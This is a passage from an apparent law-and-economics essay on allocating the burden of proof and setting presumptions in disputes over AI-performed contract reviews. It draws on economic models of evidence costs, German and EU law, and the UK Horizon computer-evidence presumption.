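The judges in the Remote Labor Index seem much more consistent, agreeing 94.4% of the time, but that figure is weak evidence of how well they agree on close cases. Almost all the work was bad, so they had few chances to disagree. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare two pieces of AI work with each other, the judges agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers expect agreement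 on acceptability to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

Lawyers should agree more often about the contract review, since they only have to decide whether a contract contains a certain clause, but a small error could still change the result. If the review correctly flagged 190 contracts and missed eleven, it falls just below the promised 95%. If a lawyer overlooks one of those misses, the score becomes 190 out of 200, exactly 95%, and the AI contractor wins. The same happens if the lawyers cannot agree whether an ambiguous contract should count.

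### Why a benchmark rate does not settle a case

A court can't simply look up the failure rate of the system that did the work and apply it to the dispute, partly because the rate varies so much with the task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both the Remote Labor Index and *GDPval* are well defined and relatively self-contained. Real jobs often come with vague instructions and missing files, which would make failures more common. On the other hand, a contractor can turn down jobs that its system does badly, which a benchmark would include.

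A court also cannot work out the risk of bad work from the size of the job. The Center for AI Safety found that AI systems did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. The systems failed at some quick tasks, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

Rates also go out of date quickly. In the November ranking that Welingelichte Kringen reports, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the projects and its successor, Fable 5.2, completed 41.3%. A statutory rate for AI work in general could be wrong before the first case reached a hearing. A court that wants to use a rate should ask for one that covers the version and settings the contractor used at the time of the job.

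The most serious difficulty is that disputed jobs are not a random sample of all jobs. Suppose a hundred customers each buy a contract review, and twenty of the reviews are bad. If twelve customers with bad reviews complain, along with four whose reviews were good, 75% of the disputes are about bad work. Now suppose the law changes so that customers who complain get their money back unless the contractor proves the work was good. Forty customers with good reviews might then complain. If the same twelve customers with bad reviews complain, only 23% of the disputes are about bad work, even though the quality of the reviews hasn't changed.

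Customers' behaviour therefore depends on the burden-of-proof rule, which the defect rate is supposed to help choose. The contractor's behaviour depends on the rule too, and if the rule tempts it to skimp, the defect rate itself may rise. Settlements distort the sample further, because a contractor that knows its work was terrible will often refund the money quietly, which leaves the harder cases for the court.

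### A defect rate for the example

The contract review should go better than most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a failure rate of 60% or 80% would be surprising. The review involves only text, and even in 2025, data retrieval and report writing were among the tasks AI systems did well in the index. The AI contractor has also chosen to sell this service, presumably after trying it.

However, even a system that is good enough on average will sometimes fall short. Suppose the AI contractor's system finds 96% of clauses on average, and this customer's contracts contain 200. It will miss eight on average, but sometimes it will miss eleven or more, which breaks the promise. If each clause has the same independent chance of being missed, that happens in 18% of reviews. The table gives the result for other averages.

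| Share of clauses the system finds on average | Share of reviews that find less than 95% |
|---|---|
| 98% | under 1% |
| 97% | 4% |
| 96% | 18% |
| 95% | 42% |

In practice, misses tend to come in groups, for example when a batch of contracts is badly scanned. That makes unusually bad reviews more common, so the first three figures are probably too low.

A range of 5% to 50% seems defensible. The low end suits a system that finds about 97% of the clauses on average. The high end suits one that averages slightly less than 95%, perhaps because the contractor tested it on easier contracts than the customer's. The range is wide because a difference of two or three points in average accuracy changes the result so much, and neither party is likely to know that average precisely for these contracts.

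From here on, the example uses a defect rate of 20%, meaning that one in five contract reviews like this one finds less than the promised 95% of the clauses. The figure is illustrative, like the others in the example. It is a share of reviews, not clauses, so a defective review may still have found 94% of the clauses. The rate applies to reviews as the contractor delivers them, before any customer has complained or discovered a missed contract.

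## Choosing who starts with the burden of proof

Many laws give the customer the burden of proof after *acceptance*, the customer's act of taking the work as performance of the contract. Few laws use defect rates to decide who starts with the burden, for example by making the customer prove that a contract review was bad because four in five are good.

### Starting rules in force

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has enacted, assigns the burden of proof in some disputes over sales of goods. The New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014) contains New York's version of section 2-607. A buyer must pay the contract price for any goods it accepts, and under subsection (4) it must prove any breach affecting them. A buyer can accept goods by keeping them after a reasonable chance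 to inspect them.

Section 2-607 covers goods, so it probably does not apply to the contract review in the example, which is a service. A court would hardly need it there anyway, because a customer who sues for its money back already has the burden of proof under the ordinary default. The section could apply to AI software that a customer buys and runs itself, because American courts have often treated packaged software as goods.

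German law covers AI work more easily. Under a work contract in the German Civil Code, the contractor owes a result, which can be a report as well as a building. Until the customer accepts the work, a contractor that wants its fee has to prove that the work is sound. After acceptance, a customer who says that the work was not what the contract required has to prove it under section 363. If the contractor promised only effort, the contract is a service contract, which has no acceptance stage, and a customer who wants damages would normally have to prove a breach.

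The promise to find 95% of the clauses would probably make the contract for the review a work contract. But the customer paid the full fee and relied on the review when its owners sold the company, so a German court would probably find that the customer had accepted the work. If the customer had discovered the problem before accepting, it could have withheld the fee, and the AI contractor would have had to prove that the review met its target. Customers will often accept AI work before they find its errors, because the errors are hard to see.

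Section 640 of the German code requires the customer to accept work that conforms to the contract, and the customer may not refuse it over trivial defects. A contractor that has finished can set a reasonable deadline, and the law treats the work as accepted unless the customer refuses in time and names at least one defect. (A consumer must first be warned about this.) The deadline stops a customer from delaying acceptance just to keep the burden of proof on the contractor. However, an AI contractor can produce in an hour a report that takes weeks to check, then set a deadline that leaves time to read the report but not to test it. A wary customer might respond by naming the first error it finds, whether or not that error breaks the contract.

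In consumer contracts for digital content and digital services, the European Union puts the burden on the trader. Under Article 12 of Directive 2019/770, if a fault becomes apparent within a year of supply, the trader must prove that the service met the contract when it was supplied. If the service is supplied continuously, the trader has the burden for any fault that appears during the contract. The trader does not have the burden if it shows that the consumer's equipment was incompatible with the service and that it had clearly explained the technical requirements beforehand. The burden can also shift to a consumer who refuses to help find out whether their equipment caused the fault.

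The directive would cover someone who subscribes to an AI chatbot for personal use. It does not cover the company in the example, because it protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or business. It also excludes services that merely use digital tools, such as legal advice that a lawyer sends by email. That exclusion might or might not apply to an AI system that reviews a tenant's lease without a lawyer. Even if article 12 applied, it would help only a tenant who noticed that something was wrong.

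The directive's recitals justify the rule partly by the trader's better access to technical information. Hay and Spier express the same consideration as a formula in their model.

### A formula for the cheapest starting rule

Hay and Spier look for the rule that minimizes the parties' expected spending on evidence. In their model, only the party with the burden presents evidence, and only when the evidence favours that party. A customer with the burden therefore pays for evidence only when the work was defective, and an AI contractor with the burden pays only when the work was sound.

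The expected cost of each rule is the chance that somebody will have to pay, multiplied by what that party would pay. The customer should have the burden if

chance of defective work × customer's cost of proving it < chance of sound work × contractor's cost of proving that

Both chances depend on what the court already knows about the case, which Hay and Spier call the signal. In their example, a patient sues a surgeon. A failed operation is a weak signal of carelessness if that operation often fails even when the surgeon is careful. An instrument left inside the patient is a strong signal, because careful surgeons almost never leave one there.

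Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, brings the signal into the calculation. The chance of defective work given the signal equals the chance of seeing the signal after defective work, times the general defect rate, divided by the overall chance of seeing the signal. The same division appears in the chance of sound work, so it cancels out. The customer should then have the burden if

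P(signal | defective) × P(defective) × customer's cost < P(signal | sound) × P(sound) × contractor's cost

where P(signal | defective) means the probability of the signal if the work was defective.

To show why plaintiffs usually have the burden, Hay and Spier suppose that 90% of people comply with the law and that proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. The plaintiff then keeps the burden unless P(signal | breach) × 0.1 × 1.5 is greater than P(signal | compliance) × 0.9. This requires the signal to be more than six times (0.9 / 0.15) as likely after a breach as after compliance.

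Hay and Spier suggest that courts make plaintiffs prove most issues because three conditions usually hold: proof costs the plaintiff little more than it would cost the defendant, most people comply with the law, and the signal of wrongdoing could have an innocent explanation. A missed contract has an innocent explanation, since a promise of 95% allows some misses. The other two conditions are less certain to hold for AI work. A contractor may have records that would be expensive for the customer to obtain and interpret, and some AI services may be defective much more than 10% of the time.

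### The formula applied to the contract review

In the example so far, only a full re-review, at $100,000, would satisfy the adjudicator. Now suppose that a smaller check would be enough, and that its cost depends on whether the party doing it has the run records. These records include a score for how likely each contract is to contain the clause. A party with the records can pay a lawyer to read only the 120 unflagged contracts with the highest scores, which costs $3,000 at $25 each. A party without them has to pay a lawyer to read a random sample of 600, which costs $15,000.

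The customer could demand the records through discovery, which lets each party obtain the other's evidence before trial, but this may not save it much. Hay and Spier point out that a plaintiff who does not know which of the defendant's files matter may search all of them, because it has no reason to believe a defendant who says a particular file is useless. They count this search as part of the plaintiff's cost.

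If the AI contractor runs the system and keeps the records, putting the burden of proof on the customer has an expected cost of 20% × $15,000, or $3,000. Putting it on the contractor has an expected cost of 80% × $3,000, or $2,400. The contractor should therefore bear the burden, though this saves only $600 per dispute.

If the customer hosts the system on its own computers and keeps the records, the costs swap. The expected cost is then $600 (20% × $3,000) if the customer has the burden and $12,000 (80% × $15,000) if the contractor has it, so the customer should have it.

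The defect rate in the example could plausibly have been anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the table also shows both ends of that range.

| Who holds the records | Defect rate | Expected cost if the customer has the burden | Expected cost if the contractor has it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 5% | $750 | $2,850 | Customer |
| Contractor | 20% | $3,000 | $2,400 | Contractor |
| Contractor | 50% | $7,500 | $1,500 | Contractor |
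| Customer | 5% | $150 | $14,250 | Customer |
| Customer | 20% | $600 | $12,000 | Customer |
| Customer | 50% | $1,500 | $7,500 | Customer |

If the contractor holds the records, the answer to who should start with the burden of proof changes at a defect rate of one in six, or about 17%. If the customer holds them, the answer stays the same until the rate passes five in six. Legislators and courts are unlikely to know a service's defect rate well enough to tell whether it is above or below one in six. A legislator could much more easily write a rule about who keeps the records than one about defect rates, because the parties can usually establish who keeps them without an expert.

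These calculations leave out the missed contract, which is some evidence that the review was defective. If the customer hosts the system, the customer keeps the burden unless such a miss is more than 20 times as likely to turn up after a defective review as after a sound one ($12,000 divided by $600). One missed contract is much weaker evidence than that. If the contractor holds the records, the contractor already has the burden under the formula, and any sign of bad work strengthens that result.

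The burden of proof can fall on different parties for different issues. Someone sued over a debt usually has to prove that they have already paid it, which Hay and Spier explain by the ease of producing a receipt. In the US Tax Court, the taxpayer usually has the burden, even though the tax authority is claiming the money, because the taxpayer has better access to their own financial records. By the same reasoning, if the customer disputes that the system read every contract twice, the AI contractor should have to prove this, since it could easily do so with its logs. The customer is better placed to prove that the files were complete because it supplied the contracts.

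### When neither side knows whether the work was good

The formula depends on assumptions that Hay and Spier state: both parties can obtain the evidence and know what it shows, the evidence settles the question to the required standard, the court sees either all of it or none, and a party that would win by presenting it would find doing so worth the cost. Each of these assumptions can fail in a dispute over AI work.

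Neither party in the example knows how good the whole review was. The customer has found one missed contract, which is little evidence about the rest. The AI contractor has the records but has not compared them with the contracts. Whoever has the burden must therefore pay for that comparison before learning whether it will help their case.

A customer that knew the review was defective would spend $15,000 on a check to recover $20,000. A customer that saw a 20% chance of a defect would be paying $15,000 for an expected return of $4,000. The check is worth buying only if the customer is more than 75% sure of winning. With the burden on the customer, then, the customer gives up without spending the $3,000 in the table, and the contractor keeps its fee for defective reviews as well as sound ones.

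The contractor is in a better position if it holds the records. It would pay $3,000 for an 80% chance of keeping $20,000, worth $16,000 on average, so it runs the check every time. That costs $3,000 rather than the $2,400 in the table, because the contractor also pays for the check when the result is bad, but in return the right side usually wins. Uncertainty therefore makes the case for giving the contractor the burden stronger than the formula suggests, as long as the contractor can check cheaply.

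If it cannot, and proof costs either side $100,000, the formula gives a misleading answer. Neither side would spend that much over a $20,000 fee, so neither rule would lead to any spending on evidence. Yet the formula gives expected costs of $20,000 with the burden on the customer and $80,000 with it on the contractor, which seems to be a strong reason to put it on the customer. Hay and Spier's formula counts only the cost of proof because, under their assumptions, the right side wins under either rule. When proof costs more than the fee, the rules differ in how many cases they get wrong, and a legislator should compare those errors instead.

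The comparison must account for how the rule affects who complains. In the earlier illustration of a hundred reviews, 12 customers with bad reviews complained under either rule, but complaints about good reviews rose from four to 40 when the law favoured the customer. If nobody can afford proof, the rule that favours the contractor wrongly denies 12 refunds, while the rule that favours the customer wrongly grants 40. On these figures, the customer should have the burden. A legislator who counts errors this way need not rely on the share of disputes that are about bad work, which depends on the rule.

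That count leaves out the contractor's reaction, and a contractor that nobody can hold to account may produce more bad reviews. Hay and Spier show that the burden does not affect how much care a defendant takes if their assumptions hold and the law requires an efficient level of care, but they make no claim about whether this is true in practice. Sanchirico (2008) argues in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that a dispute over one party's conduct gives the strongest incentive if the other party has the burden, which is relevant to how far a presumption should favour either side.

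Uncertainty about the merits also affects whether people sue and whether they settle. In a companion article, *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), Hay adds these decisions to the model and calls them critical to using the burden well. The joint paper treats settlement briefly. If the work was defective and the customer has the burden, settling saves the $15,000 the customer would spend on proof, but the two sides may spend some of that saving arguing over how to divide it.

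The assumption that the court sees all the evidence or none of it is also doubtful. Hay and Spier defend it by supposing that if one side presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. A customer cannot do that if only the contractor has the records. The contractor could show the court a few hundred contracts that the system handled well and leave out a batch that failed to open. The system's scores can mislead even an honest contractor, because a clause that the system misread may have a low score and so be left out of the check of the 120 doubtful contracts.

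A court could avoid some of this by appointing its own expert. In Hay and Spier's model, that usually costs more than giving one party the burden, because the court has to pay for an investigation whatever the truth is, while a party that knows the truth pays for one only if the result will help its case. In the example, an expert with access to the contractor's records would cost $3,000 in every case, while giving the burden to a contractor that knows how good its work was would cost an expected $2,400. A contractor that doesn't know would also have to spend $3,000 every time. The court's expert would then cost no more, and would have no reason to hide the bad batch.

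### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal law has a starting rule that lawmakers chose mainly because computers usually work. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the software has to prove that it worked.

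A defendant has only to raise a doubt to rebut that presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that the evidence needed to do so is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the news site Post Office Scandal, describes a presumption that machines are working properly if they seem to their users to be doing so. An accounting program with a hidden fault can pass that test, and so can a flawed contract review that looks complete.

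The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches, over money missing from their accounts. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them on evidence from the Post Office's faulty accounting software, Horizon. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, reports that more than 100 won appeals before the government introduced legislation in May 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions.

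The presumption was only part of the cause. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it in January 2025. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry warned that a new rule would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose evidence, which had occurred in the Post Office cases. Section 69 may have given only limited protection. In 1998, while it was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000 from a branch that used Capture, the Post Office's previous software. Forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has referred her case to the Court of Appeal.

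Still, the presumption left subpostmasters to find faults in a system that the Post Office controlled. Hay and Spier's formula, though written for civil cases, helps show why this was a mistake. Suppose that only one disputed shortfall in a hundred came from a software fault. Under the formula, the Post Office would still have to prove that Horizon had worked if finding a fault cost a subpostmaster more than 99 times what it cost the Post Office to prove there was none. For somebody with no access to the system, the cost may be practically unlimited. The one-in-a-hundred figure may also be too low, because shortfalls that honest people cannot explain are more likely than ordinary accounts to involve a fault.

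A powerful opponent can also make proof more expensive. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. Hay and Spier observe in a footnote that delay and misleading evidence can raise costs for the party with the burden. If an AI contractor disputed every sample, the customer's $15,000 check could easily cost $30,000, and the customer would have no reason to buy it.

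Reform has been slow, partly because of concern about its effect on prosecutions. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* includes the argument of a former minister, Viscount Camrose, that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. The Ministry of Justice tried to narrow the problem by proposing to change the rule only for evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, and not for evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Under that proposal, the reform would cover the contract review's list of flagged contracts but not the contracts themselves.

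In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the amendment after debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March, peers debated a redrafted version. Lord Keen complained that the ministry's call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier and asked where the government now stood. By then, discussion had turned to changing the rules of criminal procedure. One peer objected that this would leave the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

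In May, the committee that writes those rules approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee's agenda describes the draft rules as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they appear to stop well short of restoring section 69. The committee signed a set of rule amendments in June, but its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contains nothing about computer evidence.

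Courts can already ask how an AI system reached its output, without waiting for a new rule. In *Abbott v MOD* (2026), an English civil case, the court gave no weight to expert evidence that relied on an AI tool, because nobody could examine the tool's workings or understand how it had produced its results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) notes that the court did not analyse the point in detail. In the United States, the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence has considered a new Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence that would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if it came from a human expert. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the committee recommended no action for now and planned further study.

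A legislator can choose a starting rule for AI work that falls between presuming every system works and requiring proof in every case. The customer could keep the burden of persuasion while the AI contractor has the burden of production on anything its own records would show. In the contract review, once the customer identified a missed clause, the contractor would have to produce the scores and logs. The customer could then pay a lawyer about $3,000 to review the 120 doubtful contracts, but would still lose if the adjudicator remained undecided.

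## Setting how strongly a presumption favours one side

A weak presumption against the AI contractor might require it only to produce its test results, while a strong one might make it lose the dispute unless it proves that its work met the target. A stronger presumption gives the contractor more reason to work carefully, but it also gives the customer more to gain from complaining about good work.

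*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) models how the strength of a presumption affects effort and lawsuits. *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation* (Bernardo and Talley, 1999) solves a version of that model in which the party that sues presents its evidence first, as in an ordinary trial. The explanation below follows the 1999 version.

### A model of effort and lawsuits

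A contractor earns a fixed fee and chooses between careful and careless work. Careful work costs it more, and the customer cannot see which it chose, only whether the result is good or bad. Careful work leads to a good result with probability p, and careless work with probability 1 − p, where p is at least one half. The customer may sue only after a bad result, paying a fixed amount F to prepare and file the complaint. If it does, both sides buy evidence, and the contractor pays damages D if it loses.

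In the contract review, let a bad result mean that a supplier leaves by using a clause that the review missed. Suppose this happens after 25% of careful reviews and 75% of careless ones, so p is 0.75. Suppose also that careful work costs the AI contractor an extra $1,500, perhaps for running the system twice and comparing the two lists. (The 25% is not the defect rate, because a review can keep its promise and still miss a clause that causes trouble.)

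The customer's chance of winning is

C / (C + b × A)

where C is the amount of evidence the customer brings, A is the amount the contractor brings, and b is the weight the court gives the contractor's evidence. If b is 1, the court weighs both sides' evidence equally. If b is 3 and both bring the same amount, the customer wins a quarter of the time. At b = 0, the contractor's evidence counts for nothing, so the presumption in the customer's favour is conclusive. Bernardo and Talley also give the example of a court that admits all of the customer's evidence but only 70% of the contractor's, which makes b equal to 0.7.

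No court uses a number like b, and Bernardo and Talley acknowledge that real burdens of production look more like all-or-nothing rules than matters of degree. Legal rules can still be roughly ranked by b. A presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion to the contractor corresponds to a lower b than one that shifts only the burden of production.

In Bernardo and Talley's model, evidence may be true or false and only improves a party's odds of winning, whereas in Hay and Spier's it settles the question. Careful contractors have an advantage only because their evidence is cheaper. A unit of evidence costs the customer cP, a careful contractor cH and a careless contractor cL (H and L stand for high and low effort). Bernardo and Talley assume that cH is lower than cL because a careless contractor needs evidence that contradicts what it did. Producing such evidence may take long searches, coached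 witnesses or even bribes.

### The two thresholds

To solve the model, start with the trial and work backwards. The contractor sees the customer's evidence and buys its own until a further dollar of spending would save less than a dollar in expected damages. The customer foresees this response and chooses the amount of evidence that suits it best. If the customer knew that the contractor's unit cost was c, its expected gain from the trial, after paying for evidence but before paying to file, would be

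(D × c) / (4 × b × cP)

A contractor with a higher unit cost defends itself less, so the customer gains more by suing it. A higher b reduces the gain. (The formula applies as long as b is high enough for the contractor to defend itself at all.)

The customer sues if this gain is more than F. Setting the two equal and solving for b gives one threshold for a careful contractor and another for a careless one:

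lower threshold = (D / 4F) × (cH / cP)

upper threshold = (D / 4F) × (cL / cP)

In the example, D is the $20,000 fee and F is $1,000, so D / 4F is 5. One unit of evidence is the amount that costs the customer $1, so cP is 1. If a unit costs a careful contractor 50 cents and a careless one $1, the thresholds are 2.5 and 5.

If b is below 2.5, the customer gains by suing even a contractor that worked carefully. The customer therefore sues after every bad result, and the contractor, expecting this, works carefully to avoid one. If b is above 5, the customer does not gain by suing even a careless contractor, so nobody sues and the contractor has no reason to work carefully.

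Between the thresholds, suing pays only if the contractor is likely enough to have been careless. If customers never sued, contractors would be careless, so customers would start suing. If customers always sued, contractors would be careful, so suing would no longer pay. In the only stable outcome, contractors work carefully some of the time and customers sue after some of the bad results. The table shows how often each happens in the example.

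| b | Reviews done carefully | Bad results that lead to a suit | All reviews that lead to a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 91% | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 63% | 62% | 27% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The thresholds depend on the size of the claim and the cost of evidence. If the fee were $3,000 and nothing else changed, the upper threshold would be 0.75. A court that weighed both sides' evidence equally would then deter every suit, and the contractor could be careless without risk. If the customer could sue for the $400,000 loss of its supplier, the thresholds would be 50 and 100, so suing would be worthwhile even under a strong presumption in the contractor's favour. A statute that set one strength of presumption for all AI work would therefore affect small and large jobs very differently.

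Bernardo, Talley and Welch conclude that the best presumption for society balances the cost of lawsuits against the cost of careless work, and that it may be strong or moderate. At b = 2 in the example, the customer spends $2,250 on each suit, including the filing cost, and the contractor spends about $2,190 defending it. The expected payment is only $2,500, because the customer wins one suit in eight. Averaged over all reviews, suits cost about $1,110 per review, and careful work costs another $1,500. In return, the chance of a bad result falls from 75% to 25%, which is worth the cost if a bad result does more than about $5,200 of damage. Below that amount, a presumption strong enough to stop all suits would be cheaper overall, even though every contractor would then be careless.

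At b = 0, the contractor does not defend itself, so a suit costs only the $1,000 for filing. Bernardo and Talley compare this extreme to strict liability, under which a party pays for a bad result whether or not it was careless. It also resembles a contract that pays less after a bad result. In the example, a careful contractor would refund $20,000 after a quarter of its reviews, an average of $5,000 per review, and would presumably raise its fee to cover that. The arrangement is cheap to run and encourages careful work, but only because the model does not let customers sue after a good result.

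### Why protecting the contractor can lead to more suits

In the table, the share of reviews that lead to a suit rises from 16% to 27% as b goes from 3 to 4, even though the court then gives more weight to the contractor's evidence.

Part of the reason is that contractors have less to fear from each suit when b is higher, so they work carefully less often and there are more bad results. But customers also sue after a larger share of those bad results, 62% instead of 55%, because a bad result is now a stronger sign of carelessness. Bernardo and Talley prove that this effect outweighs the way a higher b directly discourages suing if effort matters enough to the outcome, meaning if p is high enough.

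As b rises toward 5, the share of reviews that lead to a suit increases to about half. Above 5, it drops to zero. A legislature that tried to reduce suits by gradually strengthening the contractor's position could therefore cause more of them, until the presumption became strong enough to end both the suits and the careful work.

Court records of wins and losses would not show whether most customers' complaints were baseless. Between the thresholds, customers gain nothing on average from suing, so their expected damages equal what they spend. In the example, they spend $1,000 on filing and $1,000 on evidence to claim $20,000, so they must win 10% of their cases, whatever b is. But only 23% of the suits would concern careless work at b = 3, compared with 64% at b = 4.

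These percentages depend on the model's formula for the chance of winning and on parties calculating as precisely as it assumes. The general warning against judging contractors' care by the number of suits or the customers' success rate seems more reliable.

### When good work is no easier to defend than bad

The two thresholds differ only because careful contractors can defend themselves more cheaply, which may not be true of AI work. A contractor that ran its system once and one that ran it twice could give the court similar test reports and expert opinions, and an AI system could draft a persuasive defence for either at the same cost. The careful contractor would have an advantage only if it had evidence that a careless one could not easily imitate, such as trustworthy records of the second run.

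Bernardo and Talley assume unequal costs, but their equations can still be solved when the costs are equal. If cH and cL are both 1 in the example, both thresholds are 5, and the middle region disappears. The customer no longer needs to guess whether the contractor was careful, because its expected gain is the same either way. It sues after every bad result if b is below 5 and never sues if b is above 5. Adjusting the presumption within either range does not change how often the customer sues after a bad result.

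The contractor may still work carefully when b is below 5, but only because careful work leads to fewer bad results. At b = 4, a contractor that is sued expects to lose about $4,690 in damages and defence costs, however well it worked. A careful contractor is sued after 25% of its reviews and loses an average of about $1,170 per review, while a careless one is sued after 75% and loses about $3,520. Careful work therefore saves about $2,340 per review, more than the $1,500 it costs.

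The result is harsh on good contractors. All contractors work carefully at b = 4, so every contractor that customers sue did careful work and was unlucky. The court cannot spare them, because it cannot tell them from careless contractors on the evidence.

If luck affected results more, the incentive to work carefully could fail. Suppose bad results followed 40% of careful reviews and 60% of careless ones. At b = 4, careful work would save only about $940, so contractors would be careless even though customers sued after every bad result. A stronger presumption in the customer's favour could restore the incentive, but careful contractors would lose more money each time they were unlucky.

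### When customers complain about good results

Bernardo and Talley explain in a footnote that they left out lawsuits brought after good results because they would complicate the analysis without adding much insight. The omission matters a great deal for AI work, because the customer may be the only one who knows how the work turned out, and the customer can usually find something wrong with even a sound review.

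If the court cannot tell a good result from a bad one, then at b = 2 in the original example, suing a careful contractor brings the customer an expected profit of $250. The customer would therefore sue after every review, good or bad. Careful work would no longer protect the contractor from suits. It would only make the contractor's defence cheaper, by about $1,760 per suit, which is barely more than the $1,500 that careful work costs.

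If good work is also no easier to defend than bad, no value of b can make the contractor work carefully. Below the threshold, the customer always sues, and the contractor loses the same amount however well it worked. Above the threshold, the customer never sues. In both cases the contractor does better by being careless. A presumption can encourage good work only if the court can distinguish it from bad work, either through the result or through evidence that is easier for a careful contractor to produce.

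The model also leaves out settlements, reputations, and anything the customer did to cause the bad result, such as supplying illegible scans. It fixes the damages in advance and assumes that the contractor knows whether it worked carefully. An AI contractor may know how many times it ran its system without knowing whether that was careful enough.

How tempting it is to reject sound work depends on a few quantities. A customer gains by doing so if

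r × D > K + V

where r is the chance that the customer gets its money back, or keeps it if it has not yet paid. D is the amount in dispute, K is what the complaint costs the customer, and V is the value of everything the customer loses by rejecting the work. V can include the use of the work, future business with the contractor and any penalty for complaining in bad faith.

Suppose a complaint costs the customer $1,000. If the AI contractor has the burden of proof and proof costs $100,000, it will give up the fee, so r is close to 1 and the customer gains by rejecting sound work unless V is more than $19,000. If proof costs the contractor only $3,000, a settlement of up to $3,000 replaces r × D, and the customer could still gain if V is less than $2,000. If the customer has the burden and needs a $15,000 check to make its case, it will rarely gain by rejecting sound work, because the check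 will probably show that the work was sound.

V is often small for AI work. A shop can demand a faulty washing machine back before giving a refund, but a customer that has read a list of flagged contracts can return the list and still remember its contents. A customer that plans to buy more reviews risks losing future business with the contractor, but a company that is about to be sold may not. A customer that has not yet paid has a further advantage because it can withhold the fee at almost no cost and leave the contractor to sue.

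A strong presumption for the customer is therefore safer when something else raises K or V. For example, if customers who lost had to pay the contractor's $3,000 proof cost, it would be much riskier for them to knowingly claim that a sound review was defective. But the rule would also discourage honest customers who were unsure whether their review was defective.

### When the party with the burden often fails to prove its case

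Hay and Spier found that the burden of proof need not affect how careful people are. *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) shows that this conclusion depends on a party with a true case always being able to prove it. In the paper's model, that party may fail, and the effect of such failures depends on who has the burden.

If the law presumes that the defendant was careful, a careless defendant escapes liability when its carelessness cannot be proved. When proof fails often enough, the defendant never pays and has no reason to take care. If the law presumes carelessness, a careful defendant sometimes cannot prove that it was careful. As proof fails more often, this rule turns into strict liability. In this model, strict liability still encourages care, because careless work leads to more accidents and the defendant pays for all of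 them.

In the contract review, the difference can be large. Guerra and colleagues assume that the victim knows when the defendant was careless. Even then, a check that costs $15,000 in a dispute over a $20,000 fee is worth buying only if it succeeds more than three times in four. If the customer has the burden of proof, the AI contractor therefore works carefully only if customers can prove real carelessness that often. If the burden is on a contractor that can present its own proof for $3,000, careful work is worthwhile no matter how often that proof fails, because the contractor still has fewer bad results to answer for.

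Guerra and colleagues say this qualifies Sanchirico's argument for putting the burden on the other party. They recommend presuming carelessness where the defendant controls the evidence, as in medical malpractice and product defect cases. An AI contractor that holds all the logs is in a similar position.

The conclusion can reverse if parties can produce false evidence. If careless contractors can fake proof of care more often than careful ones fail to prove it, a presumption of carelessness can turn into a rule of no liability, because almost everybody rebuts it. An AI contractor would benefit if it could generate a convincing log of a second run that never took place. Likewise, if customers can easily fake evidence of carelessness, a presumption of care can turn into strict liability. Guerra and colleagues expect cross-examination and opposing evidence to catch some of the falsehoods, but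 in a $20,000 dispute the parties may not be able to afford much of either.

The model also assumes that nobody invents an accident. It therefore supports a presumption against the contractor when customers complain only after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show whether the benefit of that presumption would outweigh the harm from baseless complaints.

A presumption can treat both sides equally instead of favouring one. When two motor vehicles collide, the Italian Civil Code presumes that both drivers contributed equally to the damage. A driver who proves that they drove carefully escapes liability, and if neither can prove it, they share the loss. A court deciding whether a disputed fact happened must normally find for one side, but a legislature can tell it to divide the loss.

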